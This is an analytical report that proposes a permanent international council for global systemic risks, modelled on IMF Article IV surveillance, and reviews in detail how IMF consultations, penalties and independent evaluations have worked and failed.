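# A Standing International Council for Global Systemic Risks, Modelled on IMF Surveillance

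## The proposed council and the problem it is meant to solve

The Global Risk Governance Council (the Council) is a design for a permanent international body that would watch for risks that can spread across countries and sectors, such as pandemics, financial collapse, climate shocks and failures of advanced AI. No such body exists. Under the design, states would have a legal duty to take part, open their policies to regular examination, review one another, and share decisions with technical bodies and scientists. It is modelled on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which already examines the economic policies of nearly every country. No published document appears to propose a body of exactly this name, and the design has no author to credit. *The International Risk Governance Council* recounts the history of a different body, the Swiss non-profit foundation of that name, which was active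 from 2003 to 2023.

### Systemic risk and global catastrophic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and disables all or much of it. The term comes from finance. *Global Governance and Systemic Risk in the 21st Century* (Goldin and Vogel, 2010) takes its definition from Kaufman and Scott's work on banking, which distinguishes "breakdowns in an entire system" from breakdowns in its parts. The sign of a systemic breakdown is that most or all of the parts fail together. This can happen when a modest disturbance crosses a threshold and sets off a cascade of failures, when trouble spreads from one part to the next by contagion, or when a common shock hits many parts at once without any of them directly bringing down another.

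The standard example is the 2008 financial crisis. American lenders had made large numbers of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and banks bundled them into securities and sold them to investors around the world. Banks also traded credit default swaps, contracts in which one party pays the other if a borrower defaults, so the same risk could change hands hundreds of times. When the housing bubble burst, banks could not tell how exposed their trading partners were. They hoarded cash, raised their charges and sold assets below value, and credit became scarce far beyond the United States. Goldin and Vogel cite an estimate that worldwide losses would pass $4 trillion by 2010.

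Global catastrophic risk concerns the scale of harm, regardless of how it occurs. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses the term for any risk that could plausibly lead to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress. Systemic and global catastrophic risks overlap only in part. The 2008 crisis was clearly systemic but came nowhere near the 10% threshold. A large asteroid would kill people directly on impact, though the cooling and lost harvests that followed would spread harm through the world's food supply. A bad enough pandemic would be both systemic and catastrophic. The Council's remit, as the design describes it, is systemic risk, since it concerns risks that spread. Much of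 the writing about gaps in global governance concerns global catastrophic risk instead, and a designer who uses its findings should account for the difference.

### Institutions that did not keep pace

Goldin and Vogel argue that the links which made global finance efficient also made it fragile, and that the institutions in charge did not understand the change. Their explanation comes from network theory. Up to a point, more connections make a system safer, because each participant shares its losses with many others. But when a shock is large enough, the same connections spread the damage. Networks with a few heavily connected hubs cope well with random failures, most of which hit minor members, but badly with the failure of a hub. The risk is greater when participants are alike. By the mid-2000s banks around the world were pursuing much the same strategies, so they had the same weaknesses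 and tried to sell the same assets at the same time.

The number of nodes in the global financial network had risen 14-fold since 1985, and the number of links between them sixfold, according to figures Goldin and Vogel take from Andrew Haldane, then of the Bank of England. The market in privately traded derivatives, which include credit default swaps, grew from about $100 trillion at the turn of the century to about $600 trillion by the end of 2007.

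Three bodies were responsible for global financial stability: the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Forum, set up after the Asian crisis of 1997. None had binding international standards to apply. The main rules on bank capital, known as Basel II, relied heavily on large banks' own models of their risks and measured risk bank by bank, although the danger lay in what the banks held in common. National governments competed for financial business by loosening their rules. Each gained jobs and tax revenue, while the added risk fell on everyone. Goldin and Vogel treat this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it.

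They then argue that finance had the best understood and most developed system of global governance, so if it failed there, the prospects are worse for pandemics, bioterrorism, the internet and climate change, where international bodies know less and can do less. The inference is reasonable, but one crisis is limited evidence for it, and the article appeared in January 2010, when the post-crisis reforms it calls inadequate had barely begun. Later evidence supports one part of the argument. In a 2024 paper, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the Fund's in-house watchdog, still described a "fundamental asymmetry" in which no global authority has the job of managing systemic risks, while national governments keep the policy powers and respond mainly to concerns at home.

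Goldin and Vogel's argument supports the need for some response, but they acknowledge that they offer no design, and parts of their argument count against creating a new body. They criticise the US government's plan to place two new oversight councils above an already tangled set of regulators because this would lower efficiency and make international coordination harder. A world council above existing agencies is open to the same criticism. Goldin and Vogel also doubt that fairer voting and wider representation, though desirable, would have helped anyone foresee the crisis. The case for a Council therefore has to rest on its ability to notice risks that other bodies miss.

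### A map with no centre

Rhodes and Kemp, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, mapped the governance of eight hazards in 2019 and republished the map in 2024. For each hazard, they traced the treaties, agencies and expert networks that deal with it. The hazards include nuclear war, pandemics (grouped with biological and chemical weapons), climate change, AI, asteroid impact and super-volcanic eruption. Overall, they found that governance is fragmented, with membership and mandates that differ within and between hazards. They found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or to foresee them.

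The effort spent on a risk depends little on its size. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff, an annual budget of around €70 million and a regime of inspections, while the ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no means of verification. Asteroid impact had a working international network for detection and early warning. Super-volcanic eruptions had no global organisation with a mandate to manage them and no standard alert levels, although Rhodes and Kemp estimate that they occur roughly once every 17,000 years, compared with once every several hundred thousand years for a globally catastrophic asteroid impact.

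Climate governance has a different gap. It has a framework treaty, a scientific panel and several funds, yet in 2019 the main agreements contained no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point, the threshold past which a change reinforces itself. Rhodes and Kemp describe a regime built around average outcomes, with little provision for unlikely and extreme ones. Even the UN's disaster-reduction office concentrated on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale.

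Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 map is partly out of date, especially on AI, where they found almost nothing at the international level. The UN has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met on 3 March 2026, and a forum on AI governance open to all states, discussed in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Neither is a central body for global risks. In *A system under stress*, the closing essay of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape still call governance fragmented. They note that a coordinated international response begins when the chance of an asteroid impact passes 1%. No comparable arrangement exists for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, which they consider far more likely and equally catastrophic.

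Whether one body could fill such gaps is open to dispute. Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, agree that the risks reinforce one another and that fragmented efforts are poorly suited to them. But they also endorse the view that no single institution can fully deal with these risks, and favour coordinated action at levels ranging from cities and states to global bodies. The Council fits that view only if it limits itself to assessing the risks as a whole and leaves most of the work of addressing them to others. Kostakos and Gleckman (2022), in *Global Resilience Council for human security issues like climate and pandemics*, blame the division of international agencies by sector and propose a rival body.

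### How people now see the risks

The closest thing to an official list of global risks is a United Nations survey. For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the UN asked 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. The first edition, in 2024, drew on just over 1,100 people in 136 countries. (The World Economic Forum publishes a separate report with almost the same name.) The 2026 respondents came from government, business, civil society, academia and international organisations, and answered between 19 February and 24 April. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), they rated each risk on its likelihood, its severity, how soon it might arrive and how ready multilateral institutions were to handle it.

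Respondents ranked inaction on climate change as the most important risk. Large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon a risk might materialise, the biggest upward move in the survey. Technological risks ranked near the bottom of the 28 for preparedness, with AI and frontier technologies 24th and a breakdown of cybersecurity 26th. The survey also recorded 705 connections between risks, the strongest between geopolitical tension and war, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). This at least shows that the people who deal with these risks do not regard them as separate.

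The survey results measure how people perceive risks, not how likely those risks are. Thirty-six per cent of respondents expect the effects of a large-scale war to reach a significant share of humanity within a year, but this does not mean the chance of such a war is 36%. Six years after Covid-19, the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk, though the survey contains no evidence on whether a new pandemic has become less likely. According to the report, environmental risks that slipped down the list may only have become less visible, and issues that lose attention often lose funding too. A body that examined every risk on a fixed timetable would offer some protection against this, provided the timetable was not based on the survey.

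Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) also reports that respondents thought international institutions were better at detecting risks and issuing warnings than at reducing risks. A surveillance body mostly detects risks and warns about them. If the respondents are right, the Council would add to what international institutions already do better, unless its reviews changed what governments do.

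### The four features

The design answers these problems with four features.

Binding participation means that states are legally required to take part in the Council's procedures, for instance by supplying data and receiving reviewers, but a state does not necessarily have to follow the Council's advice. The requirement is meant to prevent a state whose failure could spread from avoiding scrutiny, and to remove the advantage of disclosing less than other states.

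Mandatory surveillance, in the IMF's sense, means regular official examination of members' policies and of the whole system, not spying. Its purpose is to catch risks while they are still building up, including those that arise between countries and that no single government has much reason to look for.

In peer review, states assess another state's performance against agreed standards. The hope is that a government will find it harder to dismiss criticism from other governments it must keep dealing with than a report from international staff.

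The council is meant to produce credible, usable findings by having states, technical bodies and scientists make decisions together. States have the authority to act on a warning, while the technical bodies and scientists supply the knowledge behind it and act as a check on any government that would rather play down its own risks.

Some proposals for AI governance already include parts of this idea. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for continuous assessment of each country's participation in and compliance with global AI governance, with violations counting against its reputation. The precedents it cites include the World Trade Organization's Trade Policy Review Mechanism, in which members examine one another's trade policies.

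The fourth feature looks the hardest to get right. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the relation between science and policy as a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. When this balance fails, institutions lose authority. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, raises much the same difficulty from the technical side. An assessment body for AI would need protection from commercial and geopolitical pressure, but its legitimacy would come from broad participation, which would expose it to that pressure. The report treats this as at least as much a problem of political design as a technical one.

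### Why designers look to the IMF

The IMF is an international organisation, founded in the 1940s, that lends to member countries in financial difficulty and monitors the world's monetary system. Its surveillance is an attractive model for three reasons. Membership is near-universal, so a risk has few places to build up outside its view. Article IV of the Fund's founding treaty obliges members to submit to a review of their economy and policies, called the Article IV consultation, and a government cannot simply decline. The reviews also follow a regular cycle, in good years and bad, so a visit from the Fund's economists is not in itself an accusation. Few other international arrangements combine all three features, and the Council would need each of them.

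The IMF model's appeal has limits. In Goldin and Vogel's account, the IMF was one of the bodies that failed to understand the danger before 2008. *Global Financial Architecture and the International Monetary Fund* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) includes the assessment that the Fund coordinates economic policy by exhortation and sways only the countries that need its money. Part of the reason is that nobody has settled when one country's economic policy counts as a harm to the rest, whereas trade agreements set fairly clear rules. The Council would face that uncertainty across pandemics, climate and AI as well as finance, and none of its four features gives it money to lend.

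## How IMF surveillance works, step by step

The IMF's right to review all 191 members comes from Article IV, whose present text dates from 1978. The Fund originally ran a system of par values, in which each currency had a fixed official value. After that system collapsed in the early 1970s, members replaced it with a code of conduct (IMF, 2006). Countries could now choose their own exchange arrangements, but they accepted duties in how they managed them and gave the Fund the job of checking that they met those duties.

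### What the treaty makes binding

Section 1 of the IMF's Article IV begins with a general promise to collaborate with the Fund and other members, then lists four specific duties. Two cover domestic policy. A member must "endeavor" to steer its policies towards orderly growth with reasonable price stability, and "seek" to promote stability through orderly economic and financial conditions. The two duties on exchange rates are worded more firmly. A member must avoid manipulating exchange rates to prevent balance-of-payments adjustment or gain an unfair competitive advantage, and must follow exchange policies compatible with its other undertakings.

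The choice of verbs has legal consequences. The IMF staff paper *Modernizing the Legal Framework for Surveillance* (2012) calls the exchange-rate duties "hard" because they require a result, and the domestic ones "soft" because they require only best efforts. A member must also consider how its exchange-rate policy affects other countries, while its domestic policies need only serve its own stability. A government can therefore comply fully even if its budget or banking rules endanger its neighbours.

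Even the ban on manipulation is narrow. Under a definition the Executive Board adopted in 2007, a country breaks the rule only if it deliberately uses policy to hold its currency below its proper value in order to raise its net exports. The Fund therefore has to establish intent as well as undervaluation, and it has not yet made such a finding against any member.

Under Section 3, the Fund must oversee the international monetary system and each member's compliance with Section 1. The first duty is the legal basis for multilateral surveillance (examination of the system as a whole), and the second is the basis for bilateral surveillance (examination of one country at a time). Members must give the Fund the information it needs for this work and consult with it when it asks.

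Article VIII, Section 5 imposes a broader duty to supply data. The Fund may require whatever information it considers necessary for its activities, and the treaty lists twelve items as a minimum, including official reserves, trade, the balance of payments, national income and price indices. According to an IMF legal commentary, members must also submit all their exchange control regulations and get the Fund's prior approval for some of them. The duty has two limits. The Fund must allow for a country's ability to produce the figures, so a country whose statistical office can't produce them is not in breach. And no member has to give information so detailed that it discloses the affairs of individuals or companies. The second limit matters little in macroeconomics, where national totals are usually enough, but it would be a serious obstacle for a Council that wanted to know about advanced AI,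 most of which private companies develop.

A member is therefore bound only to consult with the IMF, supply data and follow a few rules on its exchange rate and payments. Most of what an IMF team discusses with a finance minister falls outside these duties. A government can ignore the IMF's advice on budgets, interest rates, bank supervision or pensions without breaking any rule.

### How spillovers entered the country reviews

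The soft duties on domestic policy became an embarrassment after 2008, when American mortgage lending damaged economies on every continent. A 2007 Board decision, then still in force, let staff use bilateral surveillance to examine a country's effects on others only where those effects spread through its balance of payments. But much of the damage had spread in other ways, such as through falling asset prices and simultaneous panic among investors.

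IMF staff argued in 2012 that the best remedy was to amend the treaty so that members would have to take account of the spillovers of all their policies, but acknowledged that the idea lacked support. A more modest proposal in 2010, for a separate decision on multilateral surveillance, had also failed to win enough backing. The Board instead adopted the Integrated Surveillance Decision on 18 July 2012.

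The Decision made the Article IV consultation a vehicle for both bilateral and multilateral surveillance. Staff can now raise all spillovers from a member's policies, including domestic ones, that may significantly affect global stability, and can suggest alternative policies. The Decision did not change members' obligations. *The IMF's Integrated Surveillance Decision* (Bossone, 2024) explains that the Fund still cannot require a country to change a policy that harms others, provided the country is promoting its own domestic and balance-of-payments stability.

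The Decision also set procedures for multilateral consultations, in which the Fund brings several countries together to discuss a shared problem. The Fund had tried this once, in 2006, mainly because of the growing imbalance between the United States and China. Under the new procedures, the Fund would help the parties talk but leave them to find the solution.

Bossone attributes the 2012 Decision's acceptance partly to its lighter emphasis on exchange rates. The 2007 rules had centred on them, and China resisted because it expected staff to declare its currency fundamentally misaligned. Its consultations stopped for three years, although consulting is a treaty duty. They resumed in 2009 only after the Fund's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, removed the instruction that obliged staff to make that judgment. The 2012 Decision also added a principle on domestic policies, which reassured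 developing countries that rich ones would face scrutiny too.

The episode suggests that a governing board can widen the list of subjects under review quite easily, as long as it adds no duties. Adding duties later may be impossible, so the Council's founding treaty has to include the essential ones.

### One consultation from start to finish

Consultations normally take place every year. The most recent ones with China and the United States show the sequence. China's is labelled "2025", although the Board concluded it in February 2026.

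| Step | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main staff discussions | 1–10 December 2025 | 20 January–2 February 2026 |
| Discussions end | 10 December 2025 | 25 February 2026 |
| Staff complete their report | 28 January 2026 | 17 March 2026 |
| Executive Board discussion | 13 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Press release on the Board's views | 18 February 2026 | 2 April 2026 |

The Fund's rules give the Board 65 days from the end of discussions to finish, and the Chinese consultation took exactly that long.

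**Data and preparation.** Before a mission, staff send the government a data request and a list of questions, and write an internal policy note that other departments review. Chinese officials discussed statistics separately with the Fund in July 2025, five months before the team arrived.

Staff check the data they receive. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) rates China's data as broadly adequate for surveillance but lists the gaps. China publishes real output for only 9 branches of the economy, compared with an average of 26 in the G20 group of large economies. Its definition of public debt leaves out much of the borrowing by companies that local governments use to finance investment. Staff estimated this debt from the companies' accounts in a commercial database, and their figure was more than three times the official one for "hidden" debt. Adding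 such items raises their estimate of China's public debt in 2025 from 68.4% of GDP to 126.6%.

They also tested China's growth figures against indicators such as electricity use. Official growth was well above what those indicators predicted in 2005–08 and 2015–19, but they found no significant bias since the pandemic. Such checks need evidence that does not come from the government under review, and without it a Council would have to rely on governments' own accounts.

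**The mission.** The China mission included fourteen IMF staff, two of them the Fund's resident representatives. The Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, came for high-level meetings. The team met central bank and other government officials, business representatives and academics, according to Xinhua's *IMF revises up China growth forecast for 2025 on policy support* (2025). Two people from the office of China's Executive Director, who represents the country on the Fund's Board, attended the official meetings. A team of twelve conducted the US review and ended it by meeting Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell.

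**The concluding statement.** At the end of a mission, staff usually publish their preliminary findings if the government agrees. The IMF (2025) press release on China came out on the last day of the visit and already contained new growth forecasts. Like the IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2026) on the US, it included a warning that the views were those of staff and not necessarily those of the Board. The public can therefore read the staff's findings before any other government can soften them.

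**The staff report.** Back in Washington, the team writes the full report. A senior official from the regional department that ran the mission and another from the strategy department then approve it. For the United States, Nigel Chalk led the mission and also signed for the regional department, so only the strategy department's approval came from outside the team's own chain of command.

A report contains forecasts, a policy appraisal, an assessment of debt, a table of risks and an annex on how the government responded to earlier advice. For each risk in the table, staff give the expected impact, a recommended response and a likelihood, which they describe as subjective. "Low" means below 10%, "medium" 10 to 30% and "high" 30 to 50%. In the table for China, staff rate climate change as medium and cyberthreats as high, and list misuse of AI among the possible causes of cyberthreats. The Fund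 already covers some of the Council's subjects, then, though staff consider them for their possible effects on the economy.

The best-known figure in the China report is the estimate that its currency, the renminbi, was undervalued by 12 to 21%. Staff derived it in steps:

1. They took China's current account surplus, roughly what the country earns from abroad minus what it pays out. After adjustment for the business cycle it was 3.2% of GDP in 2025.
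2. A statistical model that covers many countries gave a "norm" of 0.9%, the surplus one would expect from China's economic fundamentals and desirable policies.
3. The gap was 2.3% of GDP, with a range of 1.7 to 2.9%.
4. Staff assumed that a 1% change in the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for inflation) moves the current account by 0.14% of GDP. Dividing the gap by 0.14 gives an undervaluation of 16.4%, with a range of 12.1 to 20.7%.

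The result depends on the method. Two other models, which estimate the exchange rate directly, gave an undervaluation of about 6%. Staff preferred the current-account approach, called the result preliminary and promised to revisit it when full-year data arrived.

The IMF's *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) has an equally prominent staff projection that US debt will exceed 140% of GDP by 2031. Its table shows the gross debt of all levels of government rising from 123.9% in 2025 to a projected 141.5% in 2031, which the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* of April 2026 rounds to 142%. Federal debt held by the public, the measure more common in American debate, reaches 110.1% in the same table.

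Staff called for savings or new revenue worth about 4% of GDP to put debt on a downward path, as they had in earlier years. They also described US borrowing as a growing risk to the world economy, because the global financial system depends on the market in US government bonds. The 2012 Decision brought this sort of spillover from domestic policy into country reviews, but the United States has no obligation to act on it.

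**The Board discussion.** The Executive Board has 25 directors, some representing a single country and others a group. They had about two weeks to read each report. The Board does not vote on the advice. The chair sums up the discussion, and the Fund sends the summary to the government concerned. The wording follows a published code, in which "a few" directors means two to four and "many" means ten to fifteen. When "a number of Directors" asked the United States to give more weight to climate goals in its energy policy, the phrase meant six to nine directors, short of a majority.

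The country under review responds through its own director. China's director rejected the finding on the external position, arguing that the model leaves out capital flows and trade restrictions and treats all countries alike, and that exporters had rushed goods out ahead of American tariffs. The director also disputed the staff's measure of public debt and their estimate that industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP, and said China had no "need or intention" to gain a competitive advantage through depreciation. That denial matters because, under Article IV, intent distinguishes a breach of the treaty from a disagreement about economics.

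**Publication.** The Fund presumes that the staff report will be published, but it needs the member's consent, so a government with strong objections can block the whole report. China gave its consent. A government may also ask the Fund to delete market-sensitive material and unannounced policy plans, but not material that is merely embarrassing. The published package contains the press release with the Board's views, the staff report and the director's statement, so readers can see both the criticism and the reply.

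### Watching the system as a whole

Country reviews can miss dangers that arise between countries, so the Fund also examines the global economy and financial system. Its *World Economic Outlook*, published in April and October with updates in between, contains forecasts for the world and for nearly every member. The *Global Financial Stability Report*, also published twice a year, covers markets, banks and other lenders. Both reports are public and require nothing from members beyond the data they already supply.

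The annual *External Sector Report* connects the two levels. It covers 30 economies that produce more than 90% of world output. Staff assess them with a common method because one country's surplus must be matched by deficits elsewhere. The *External Sector Report* (2026), published in July, contains the final assessment of China for 2025. OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026) quotes the result as a renminbi undervaluation of 21.3%, just above the top of the range staff had given in February. The 2025 edition of the IMF report had put the undervaluation at 8.5%. By the same method, the dollar was overvalued by 19.9%.

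The rise from 8.5% to 21.3% in one year is a reason to be careful with any single figure. Much of it reflects a larger Chinese surplus, but staff also refined the model, which changed the norms they judge each country against. For Germany, one of the two models that estimate exchange rates directly shows an undervaluation of 9.1%, while the other shows an overvaluation of 8.2%. The Executive Directors pointed to the large share of current account balances that the models leave unexplained, and asked for caution in presenting results for individual countries.

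Sobel thinks the measured gap between China's actual surplus and the surplus the model predicts may still be too low. A country that runs surpluses for years builds up foreign assets, and the model predicts a bigger surplus for a country with more of them, so the gap shrinks. Staff have proposed a correction, and the Directors disagree about it. The dispute is technical, but each option would make some members look better and others worse. A Council that scored countries on pandemic readiness or AI safety would face the same problem, with less agreement on what to measure.

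The Early Warning Exercise is the Fund's only regular search for unlikely but severe events and for ways in which one could set off another. Bossone traces it to the surveillance review that ended in October 2008. The Fund runs it twice a year with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the successor to the Financial Stability Forum. IMF staff concentrate on economic and financial risks, and the FSB concentrates on regulation. They present the results in confidence to finance ministers and central bank governors at the Fund's spring and autumn meetings.

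Secrecy lets staff name a country or a market without starting the panic they fear. But outsiders cannot check which warnings proved right, and a minister who ignores one faces no political consequences. The Council would also have to decide whether to publish its warnings. It might publish one about a new pathogen, because the public can take precautions, but keep one about a weak bank secret, because public alarm can cause the bank to collapse.

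The Financial Sector Assessment Program goes deeper into one part of the economy. Specialist teams test how banks would cope with a severe shock, judge the quality of supervision and ask whether the authorities could manage a crisis. For most countries the assessment is voluntary. In 2010, however, the Board made it compulsory for 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors were large and connected enough to endanger others. A review in 2021 raised the number to 47, of which 32 must undergo an assessment every five years and 15 every ten. (The Fund speaks of jurisdictions because the list includes Hong Kong.)

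The results feed into the annual reviews. Staff repeated the main recommendations of China's 2025 assessment in their Article IV report. For the United States, they were still following up a 2019 assessment, and in April 2026 the Directors referred to the next one as upcoming, so the five-year interval is not always met. This is still the part of the IMF model closest to what the Council needs, because it puts the extra duty on the places whose failure would do the most harm elsewhere, whether or not they are in trouble.

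### Penalties, and the case of Argentina

A member that breaks its obligations faces a series of penalties under Article XXVI of the treaty. In 2004, the Board added a public declaration of censure as an earlier step for members that fail to supply accurate data.

| Penalty | Who decides | Majority required |
|---|---|---|
| Censure over data | Executive Board | Majority of votes cast |
| Loss of access to the Fund's general resources | Executive Board | Majority of votes cast |
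| Suspension of voting rights | Executive Board | 70% of total voting power |
| Compulsory withdrawal | Board of Governors | Majority of governors, holding 85% of total voting power |

The Fund must tell the member of the complaint and hear its case before penalizing it. It can suspend the member's voting rights only if the member persists for a "reasonable period" after losing access to loans, and can expel it only after another such period. The 85% threshold gives the United States a veto over any expulsion because of its large share of votes.

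The Fund has rarely used the severe penalties. It suspended the voting rights of Sudan, Zaire and Zimbabwe, each time over unpaid debts to the Fund. The only member it has expelled is Czechoslovakia, in 1954, after a dispute in which the government refused to supply data. None of these countries lost its rights for rejecting economic advice, and the treaty does not allow the Fund to remove a member's rights for that reason.

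Argentina is the only country the Fund has censured. In 2007 its government replaced officials at the national statistics institute who were responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation then fell far below other estimates. By 2012 the government reported about 10% a year, while private economists estimated about 25%. Output figures were also in doubt, since statisticians use price indices to work out real growth. Article VIII applied because price indices and national income are both on the treaty's minimum list, and Argentina could clearly measure them.

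Early in 2012 the Board gave Argentina about six months to correct the figures. In September it found too little progress and allowed three more months. On 1 February 2013 it issued the censure and set a new deadline of the end of September 2013. Argentina introduced a new national price index in early 2014 and revised its output figures. The Board welcomed these steps but asked for more and left the censure in place. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015, and his government suspended the doubtful statistics, rebuilt the institute and began publishing a new index in June 2016. The Board lifted the censure on 9 November 2016.

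It is hard to tell how much the censure achieved. The new index came a year later, in 2014, which suggests that the pressure had some effect even on a hostile government. But Argentina fully repaired its figures only after an election, and the new government had its own reasons for wanting them to be credible, including a return to international borrowing. Until then, the next penalty, loss of access to IMF loans, had little force because Argentina had repaid the Fund in full in 2006 and did not want another programme.

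Argentina had also gone without an Article IV consultation since 2006. The Fund censured it for inaccurate data but did not penalise it for the missed consultations, although the treaty also requires them. In November 2016 the Board took up Argentina's first consultation in ten years and, at the same time, lifted the censure.

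## What IMF surveillance has achieved and where it has failed

Since 2001 the IMF has had an Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), which is independent of the Fund's management and operates at arm's length from its Executive Board. Its evaluators can read internal documents and interview the staff who wrote them, so they know more than most outsiders about how surveillance works in practice. But they cannot observe what would have happened without surveillance, and their judgements about its effects depend largely on what officials and staff tell them.

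### What staff missed before 2008

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany and Wagner 2011) assesses the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007. The evaluation team, from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, read internal and published documents, interviewed staff, directors and national officials, and discarded outlying views unless other evidence supported them. The team studied the Fund's global reports, its reviews of the financial centres where the crisis began, and its reviews of other countries. They examined whether staff had noticed the weaknesses that made a crisis possible, rather than whether staff had predicted it, and acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight.

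IMF staff mostly missed the risks that were building before the financial crisis. They did not discuss the falling standards of American mortgage lending until the crisis had begun, although the FBI had warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud in 2004. Their first analysis of subprime loans appeared in July 2007, more than six months after the trouble surfaced. They praised light regulation in the United States and recommended the American and British approaches to other rich countries. They told Germany that its banks were not profitable enough and noted that Canada's cautious banks earned less than American ones. Some of the "impediments" that staff wanted such countries to remove later helped protect them.

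Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In 2007, IMF staff still described the country's medium-term prospects as "enviable". That year, an internal task force cited the Fund's work on Iceland and the United States as examples of good financial surveillance.

Some people at the Fund saw the danger. Raghuram Rajan, then its chief economist, warned a conference of central bankers in August 2005 that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The Fund put his speech on its website, but IEO evaluators found no sign that it influenced the work programme or the main reports. One Executive Director called the good conditions of spring 2005 "the calm before the storm". The *Global Financial Stability Report* named many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and under reassuring headlines.

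Staff worried mainly about a different crisis, in which investors would abandon the dollar because of America's large external deficit. They kept urging Washington to cut its budget deficit, even after internal analysis in 2006 showed that the external deficit moved with household saving and had little to do with the budget. When the actual crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety.

The record was better in emerging markets. In 2001 the Fund started a Vulnerability Exercise to identify emerging markets at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, staff rated every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. The exercise left out rich countries, although some directors and senior staff had suggested adding them as early as 2003–04. Some senior staff later explained that telling those governments would have been uncomfortable.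 In 2009 staff applied a new version to data from 2006, and it put the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk. Because staff designed this version after the crisis, the result is weak evidence that they could have forecast the crisis, but it does show that some of the warning signs were in data they already had.

Full assessments of a country's financial sector were then voluntary, and the United States also refused repeated requests for one. Britain accepted a follow-up assessment in 2006, and staff concluded that its banking system was among the strongest in the advanced economies. Compulsory assessment would have got the Fund's specialists into the United States, but they might well have reached the same comforting conclusion there.

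### Why they missed it

The IEO found several causes and acknowledged that their relative importance was a matter of judgement. One was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unchallenged. The Fund's economists mostly believed that markets would discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. They were also inclined to defer to the central banks of rich countries, which had more data and many well-qualified economists. The models the Fund's economists favoured contained only rudimentary versions of money and asset markets, so they were poorly suited to studying how trouble in banks would affect the rest of the economy.

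Poor communication between departments made this worse. Country teams rarely took up the dangers their colleagues described in the global reports. Almost half the respondents from the regional departments said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Other departments commented on draft reports so late that the drafting team had already settled its views and made few changes.

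Staff were also reluctant to challenge large member countries. They reported no overt American pressure to change their findings, but officials in some other large advanced economies pressed them to soften criticism. More often, staff censored themselves. Several senior staff thought strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and many doubted management would support them in a dispute with a powerful government. One said staff could not speak freely because "you're owned by these governments". Smaller countries received harsher criticism, which fed complaints of unequal treatment.

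Before the 2008 financial crisis, IMF staff ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth and household debt, so missing data was not a main cause of their failure to warn of it. In April 2008 they estimated, without any new access to data, that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. This is a problem for the Council's design, which relies heavily on a duty to supply information. Such a duty would matter more for AI, where companies hold much of the evidence privately, but it would not correct a mistaken expectation that all the analysts share.

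### The repairs after the crisis

In *IMF Financial Surveillance*, Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues (2019) reviewed the Fund's financial surveillance, focusing on the years after 2012. Drawing on eight background papers, surveys, interviews and case studies of 14 countries and the euro area, they found that it had improved substantially, though no major crisis had yet tested the improvements. The Fund had completed more than 300 financial assessments since 1999, covering three-quarters of its members, and had made them compulsory for the 29 jurisdictions it then considered most important. It had also set up groups to share information between departments and invited outsiders to help review its surveillance.

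American officials doubted they would learn much from an assessment of their own system, but told the evaluators it was still worthwhile, if only to make sure that other important countries had one. This is evidence for binding participation, because a powerful state may accept scrutiny if its rivals are scrutinised too.

The improvement was uneven. In a background study for the evaluation, about 15% of country reports fully discussed how the financial sector and the wider economy affect each other. The IEO also listed three risks that the *Global Financial Stability Report* discussed at length only after they had materialised:

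- the market turmoil of mid-2013, when investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to reduce its support for the economy;
- the financial damage from the fall in commodity prices in 2014–15;
- the disturbance that spread from China's change of currency policy in 2015.

The confidential Early Warning Exercise did better in 2013. In April, a month before the turmoil began, its presenters discussed the danger of withdrawing central bank support. But only about 50 ministers and governors attend these sessions, and fewer than a third of members have direct access to them.

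The Fund's failures are easier to count than its successes. The report also warned of many dangers that never arrived, and the evaluators were less troubled by these, partly because a warning may have prompted governments to act in time. That is reasonable, but it also means nobody can calculate the Fund's true rate of false alarms. The Council would have the same difficulty, especially with rare events such as severe pandemics, where decades might pass without a test of its warnings.

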